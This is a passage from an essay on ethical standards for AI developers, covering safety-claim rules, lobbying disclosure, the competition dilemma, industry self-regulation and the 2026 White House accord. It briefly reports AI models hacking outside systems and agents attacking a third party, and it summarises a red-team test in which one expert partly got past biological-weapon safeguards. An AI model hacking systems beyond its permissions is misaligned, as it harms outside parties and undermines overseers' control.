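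The conflicts named in the third rule would include shares in the developer, stakes in its suppliers and customers, and posts at a regulator or an evaluator. Nearly everyone at a developer may own its shares, so strictly barring shareholders from deciding whether to release a model could leave nobody to make the decision. The company would then need to give the final decision to an outsider who owns no shares. The register should also list executives' large political donations related to AI policy, so that legislators would not have to trace the money themselves.

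A company could evade the fifth rule by keeping bad test results away from the people who write its web pages. To prevent this, the five days should start when anyone responsible for testing, security or safety learns that the claim is false. Within about a week, long before the repair was ready, the developer with the log-in flaw would have to withdraw any claim that it knew of no serious flaws. It would still have to warn customers, since withdrawing a claim tells them very little.

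The sixth rule would have required Anthropic to give 90 days' notice before it narrowed its security standard in May 2025. A company could still strengthen a commitment without notice.

### Testing the rule on safety claims

The fourth rule is the hardest to apply because it contains the word "reasonably", but some breaches are clear. Suppose the developer announces on 3 March that its model never writes insecure log-in code, though nobody at the company has tested this. A week later the company orders tests, and they find no problem. The announcement still broke the rule, because the company had no evidence on 3 March. The later results may justify a more careful claim, but they don't excuse the first one.

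Suppose instead that the developer runs its 300 tests on short tasks before announcing that it found no insecure log-in code. With the announcement, it publishes a summary of the results, says how rare a problem would have to be for the tests to have probably missed it, and says that it did not test long tasks. This clearly passes, even if a customer later finds a security flaw on a long task, because the company never claimed that long tasks were safe. It should then warn its other customers about the flaw.

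In the doubtful case, the developer's policy chief writes to a legislator that the company's safeguards make it "very unlikely" that anyone could use the model to help make a biological weapon. The company had earlier given 12 experts two weeks each to get round the safeguards. Eleven failed, and one obtained part of a dangerous procedure. Two of the company's three reviewers thought the evidence supported the letter, and the third did not. The letter mentions the experts but leaves out the partial success and the third reviewer's disagreement.

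The company can argue that part of a procedure is useless without the rest, and that few real attackers have the experts' skill. Its critics can answer that a real attacker may have much longer than two weeks, and that 12 trials prove little. If one of the 12 counts as a failure of the safeguards, the success rate among similar experts could be as high as about 34%, at 95% confidence. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this evidence supports "very unlikely", and the rule does not name anyone to decide. It's also unclear whether a letter to one legislator is a public claim, or whether a summary may leave out the evidence against the company.

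A revised rule could read:

> Before a developer tells the public, a customer or an official how dangerous a system is, how it tested the system or how it controls the risks, it must complete a dated file. The file must state the claim precisely enough that some finding could contradict it. It must also contain the evidence for and against the claim, any disagreement among reviewers, and a list of what the developer did not test. The developer must give a fair summary of the file with the claim. It may leave out details that would help attackers or reveal trade secrets, if it says that it left them out and whether they make the system look more dangerous. If the claim plays down a risk of severe harm, an evaluator that the developer does not control must first see the whole file and be free to publish an opinion on whether the evidence is good enough. Anyone who makes such a claim for a developer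 without a file must make clear that it is a guess.

The results for the first two cases don't change. In the third, the letter now clearly falls under the rule and breaks it, because it leaves out the partial success and the dissent, and no outside evaluator saw the file. The policy chief could have written instead that 11 of 12 experts failed to bypass the safeguards in two weeks, that one partly succeeded, and that the company does not know how a longer attack would go. The evaluator might still have disagreed with the company, but the legislator could have read both opinions.

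Hiring an evaluator takes time and money, so the revised rule requires one only for reassurances about severe harm. A warning needs a file but no evaluator, so a developer can raise an alarm quickly. A developer could avoid the work by calling every reassurance a guess, but then customers and legislators would know not to rely on these reassurances.

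## Whether developers would keep standards that no law enforces

The most serious practical objection to standards stricter than the law is that a careful company will lose influence and sales to a careless one, which may then shape the law as well. Suppose one developer follows all six rules and its main rival follows none. The developer puts its name on every campaign it pays for, while the rival pays parents' groups to write letters. The rival also tells customers that its model is the safest on the market, without publishing evidence as the developer does for each of its own safety claims.

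### The competition objection as a game

Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, offers an exact way to state the objection. Suppose developers A and B each choose between lobbying openly and lobbying through hidden sponsors. The payoffs below are invented and combine influence and sales, with A's payoff listed first.

| | B lobbies openly | B lobbies secretly |
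|---|---|---|
| A lobbies openly | 20, 20 | 0, 30 |
| A lobbies secretly | 30, 0 | 10, 10 |

If A lobbies secretly, it gets 30 units instead of 20 when B lobbies openly, and 10 instead of 0 when B lobbies secretly. A gains 10 units from secrecy either way, and the same is true for B, so both choose it and get 10 each, although both would prefer the 20 they would get by lobbying openly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round a promise to lobby openly doesn't help, because each company gains by breaking it.

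But AI developers face the same rivals on bill after bill. Suppose A and B both lobby openly until one catches the other cheating, after which both lobby secretly. A company that cheats once gains 10 units now, but if its rival finds out, it loses 10 in every later round. If there is always an 80% chance of another round, an average of four more will follow (0.8 ÷ 0.2), so a company that is caught can expect to lose 40 units. If the chance of being caught is *p*, the expected gain from cheating is 10 − 40*p*, so cheating is worthwhile only when *p* is below 25%.

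The calculation is the same whether the 40 units come from a fine or from lost customers. If the chance of exposure is only 5%, the loss has to be 200 units to deter a developer. Existing penalties are often far too small. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so a false safety claim that earns a developer $10 million would still be profitable even if the state were certain to find out.

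The model leaves out some difficulties. B's retaliation deceives legislators as much as A's cheating did, so exposing A would be better. With six developers, retaliation also hurts the ones that behaved well, and a company that never joined the arrangement has no promise to break. On the other hand, the table is based on the assumption that openness reduces influence, which may be wrong. Legislators may come to trust a company that always names itself and admits the weak points in its case, and if that trust is valuable enough, there is no dilemma.

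A company can also make its promise conditional, for example by offering to publish everything it spends on policy groups if a competitor does the same on the same day. Neither then risks being the only one to disclose. This works less well for promises to slow down development, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions to agree on limits. Asking for an exemption isn't evidence of bad faith if the agreement might be illegal without one. But officials have reason to be wary, because cartels also raise prices by agreeing to produce less. An agreement to disclose lobbying spending should raise much less antitrust concern, because it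 doesn't limit any company's output.

### Whether competition is an excuse

A chief executive who pays for hidden letters isn't excused because her rival did it first. The rival's conduct explains her decision, but she is deceiving the legislator, who has not deceived anyone. Even Carson permits bluffing only against someone who is probably bluffing too. The chief executive could instead expose the rival's letters or answer them under her own company's name.

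Competitive pressure is a better excuse when the wrong is minor and the company would otherwise fail. Most people would forgive a start-up close to bankruptcy for copying a rival's vague safety slogan, but not a haulage firm that kept exhausted drivers on the road until they ran people over, even if other firms did the same. The largest AI developers are far from failing, and losing a contract to a rival is a normal part of business.

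A more sophisticated defence is that the public will suffer if the careful company loses its influence. This may be a good reason for the company to keep lobbying. But to justify hidden sponsors, the company would have to show that open lobbying would fail and that its own policy is better for the public. Every company believes its own policy is better, so no company should decide for itself whether hidden sponsors are justified.

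### What happened in the chemical industry

Other industries show how promises between competitors have worked. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's reputation collapsed. In 1989 its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Members assessed themselves, no outsider had to check, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

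King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used a federal database in which factories report their toxic emissions, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type of production. This let them compare how quickly members and non-members improved relative to similar facilities.

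Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. So the study is fairly good evidence that the programme did not make members improve faster, but weak evidence that it slowed them down. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, and the study did not measure accidents. Without the comparison group, Responsible Care would have looked like a success, because the whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

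*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three problems with such schemes. Bad performers may join to improve their image (adverse selection), members may do less than they promised because nobody is checking (moral hazard), and companies may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding). All three could easily arise in AI, where one developer's accident makes people distrust the others.

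The American nuclear industry did better, according to research that King and Lenox cite. Its association twice gave the federal regulator its own assessments of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The industry had fewer companies, they competed less, and a regulator could punish them. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives King's later view that effective programmes rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and usually on impartial checks as well. By 2002 the chemical industry had moved in this direction, replacing its old codes and adding a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

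AI has no equivalent of the emissions database. King and Lenox observed that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is probably one of them, because developers do not have to publish comparable figures on how often their models escape control. A voluntary AI programme could fail as Responsible Care did without anyone being able to prove it.

### The White House accord

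On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The one-page agreement calls for internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start".

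The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The last column below illustrates how little a company could do and still claim to have kept each pledge.

| Pledge | Deadline | Minimum that might satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Rename an existing team |
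| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Sign a contract for a narrow audit |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | Announce a very long timeline |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 | Adopt standards that the company already meets |
| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Try to arrange a meeting |

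The companies may well do much more than this. But the pledges are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Neither Stan nor Basu describes any penalty for a company that misses a deadline.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could therefore help design a company's controls and then approve them. Desai's firm sells this kind of assessment and would gain from stricter rules on who may do it, but anyone can check her point against the accord's text.

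The accord is still better designed than the original Responsible Care in one respect, because it brings in outsiders. Companies could make it much stronger without waiting for the government. By 31 December, each could publish its auditor's name, the scope of the audit, the date of the report and a promise not to edit the report.

The threat of regulation, which King considers important, is weak here. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", but at its launch the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). One task force member, vice chair Ferguson, does have real power over the companies, and his agency is investigating two of the signatories.

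### Who could make a broken promise costly

Good intentions are not enough to make companies adopt ethical standards. Sawhney and Al Wazzan, in *Why corporate integrity is key to shaping the use of AI*, cite a survey of American business leaders in which 73% of top executives considered ethical guidelines on AI important, but only 6% had developed any. Most of these companies presumably use AI rather than build it, but the gap suggests that someone needs to press companies to act.

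Staff are well placed to press developers to keep such standards, because they see what happens inside a company and are expensive to replace. OpenAI changed its position on an Illinois liability bill after employees complained. But employees often own shares in the company, and managers can ignore their complaints. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Ignoring those warnings had consequences for the company only after journalists published them.

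Investors can vote against directors or sell their shares. But Sawhney and Al Wazzan report that only a fifth of Microsoft's investors, including Norway's sovereign wealth fund, pressed the company to manage the risks of AI-generated disinformation. Investors have little reason to object to secret lobbying that raises the value of their shares, unless they expect it to become public.

Business customers have more influence over developers' safety claims than over their lobbying. A hospital can refuse to buy a model until it sees the full audit report, including what the auditor did not examine. It is unlikely to change suppliers because a developer hid its sponsorship of lobbying in a state where the hospital doesn't operate. Patients lack the hospital's influence because they have no contract with the developer.

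Journalists and watchdog groups raise the chance of exposure, which in the game matters as much as the size of the penalty. They uncovered both The Wire by Acutus and OpenAI's funding of the children's safety coalition. But investigations are slow, and exposure can have minor consequences. Leading the Future, for example, responded to the Acutus story by dropping a vendor.

Public scorecards make it easier to compare companies. King and Lenox warn that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen", because all members look equally responsible from outside. A scorecard reveals the differences between members if it scores conduct separately from membership. For the accord, it could record whether each auditor had finished, what the auditor examined and whether the company published the findings. Awarding a point just for hiring an auditor would make it harder to tell which companies act responsibly.

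Consumer law can make some voluntary promises enforceable. If a developer promises customers that it will have every new model independently tested, then secretly stops doing so, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the promise as a deceptive practice, provided it mattered to customers' choices. Brinsa (2026) argues in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that companies' voluntary safety statements could serve as evidence in such cases.

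The Commission may be about to test this idea. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026) reports that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October. The investigation covers unfair or deceptive acts, according to an ABC News report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The Commission has not accused either company of breaking a pledge, and an investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing.

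Companies that fear such cases may also promise less, for example by writing "we aim to" instead of "we will", as the accord already does for its board meetings.

### When voluntary standards delay the law

Some critics worry more that legislators will accept voluntary standards as a substitute for law than that companies will break them. A company that offers to hire an auditor makes a bill requiring audits look unnecessary. By the time people learn that the audits are weak, legislators may have moved on to other issues.

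King and Lenox describe why an industry might be content with this outcome. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch suffer directly if the fish run out, but chemical companies were mainly protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can improve without reducing any pollution. AI developers are in between. A serious accident could hurt them too, but much of the harm would fall on outsiders.

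The reaction to the accord partly supports this worry. Basu writes that the accord made self-regulation Washington's response to a series of alarming safety failures, and that David Sacks treated it as if the work were done. But there is no evidence that Congress would otherwise have passed a law this autumn, so the accord may not have delayed one.

Voluntary standards can also lead to law, as developers' safety frameworks did in California and New York, because legislators can see that companies are able to meet them. When a company adopts a standard, it can say that it would support a law with the same content, to show that it is not trying to delay legislation. It could also publish the results by a fixed date, so that legislators can see whether the standard worked.

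### Private regulators with a legal reward

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system between voluntary promises and ordinary regulation. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, each with its own standards, and a developer could choose to join one. If that body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the law would protect the developer from tort claims (civil suits for harm) over customers' misuse of its models.

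Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that nobody yet knows which approach is best, so different approaches should compete. A private body could also pass safety information between developers who might break antitrust law by exchanging it directly. He would certify whole companies rather than single models, because models change almost weekly and a threshold that covers only the most advanced ones today will soon cover many others.

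The proposal addresses the competition objection because it would give a careful company a legal advantage over a careless one. In the earlier game, if cheating gains 10 units and a certifier has a 25% chance of discovering it, the threat of losing certification deters cheating only if the legal protection is worth more than 40 units.

But the reward can leave victims without compensation. If a criminal uses a certified model to empty someone's bank account, the victim may be unable to sue the developer or find the criminal. Private bodies that compete for developers' business also have a reason to be lenient. Ball includes safeguards against such leniency, but they rely on a government that understands the technology well enough to notice a lax certifier. Advocates of private governance often argue that governments lack this expertise.

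The protection covers only misuse by customers, so it should not stop Hugging Face from suing over an attack by a developer's own agents, or a clinic from suing over a security flaw in its log-in code. It also leaves consumer protection law in place, so a certified company could still face a case over a false safety claim. Legislators could start by offering the protection for a few years and renew it only if certified developers had fewer serious incidents than others. That comparison would require incident data from both groups.

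### A duty not to obstruct reasonable legislation

Neither Ball's proposal nor the accord covers lobbying, so a company could comply fully with both while working to defeat every binding rule. This is a good reason for a developer's ethical standards to include a duty not to obstruct reasonable legislation. If a developer blames competition for its lack of caution but fights a law that would bind its rivals too, either it thinks the law is bad or competition was never its real reason.

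The duty should still allow honest objections to a bill's drafting, such as a request for 30 days instead of 15 in the reporting rule. A developer would break the duty by paying for a campaign to frighten the bill's sponsor. A developer that favours regulation could also break it by blocking a sensible exemption for start-ups, or by defeating a moderate bill because a stricter one would harm its rivals more.

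The word "reasonable" is hard to apply because Leading the Future's donors sincerely consider many state AI laws unreasonable. A company's own statements provide a narrower test. If a bill requires only what the company says it already does, the company can hardly call the substance unreasonable, though it may fairly object to the penalties or the paperwork. This test misses many good bills, but outsiders can apply it without first agreeing about AI policy.

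### Which duties should become law

Pressure from staff, customers and journalists works best on conduct they can see. The law is most useful where a company could otherwise hide the relevant facts, and where a court can decide whether the company complied without judging its politics.

| Duty | Law or moral duty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose who funds policy campaigns and what a company asks officials to do | Law | Others can rarely discover it in time |
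| Report serious incidents and dangerous flaws | Law | Silence pays best when nobody else knows |
| Have evidence for factual claims about severe risks | Law | A court can examine the dated evidence |
| Keep auditors independent of the companies they audit | Law | Companies choose and pay the auditors |
| Give notice before weakening a published safety commitment | Law | A court need only compare dates and wording |
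| Argue honestly about policy | Mostly moral | Free speech |
| Do not use election money to frighten legislators | Moral, short of bribery | The Supreme Court protects independent spending |
| Do not obstruct reasonable legislation | Moral | The right to petition, and the vagueness of "reasonable" |

Disclosure rules have a good chance of surviving in American courts. Even in *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court upheld disclosure requirements by eight votes to one. A law on policy campaigns should exempt small donors, who may face retaliation, and should not make companies state opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined terms such as hate speech.

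A July 2026 proposal from the Federal Trade Commission shows what can go wrong when officials extend the law on deception too far. The Commission suggested that AI developers probably deceive customers if they steer a model's answers towards goals that users do not expect. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, objects that the proposal identifies no deceived consumers and ignores Supreme Court decisions on free speech. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

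Their objection is much weaker against a law on factual safety claims. Whether a model's answer about immigration is slanted is partly a political question, and officials could punish answers they dislike, but whether a company ran the 300 tests it advertised is a question of fact. A chief executive's prediction that a bill will ruin the industry should remain legal even if he has done no calculations, but a legislator can ask for supporting calculations before she votes.
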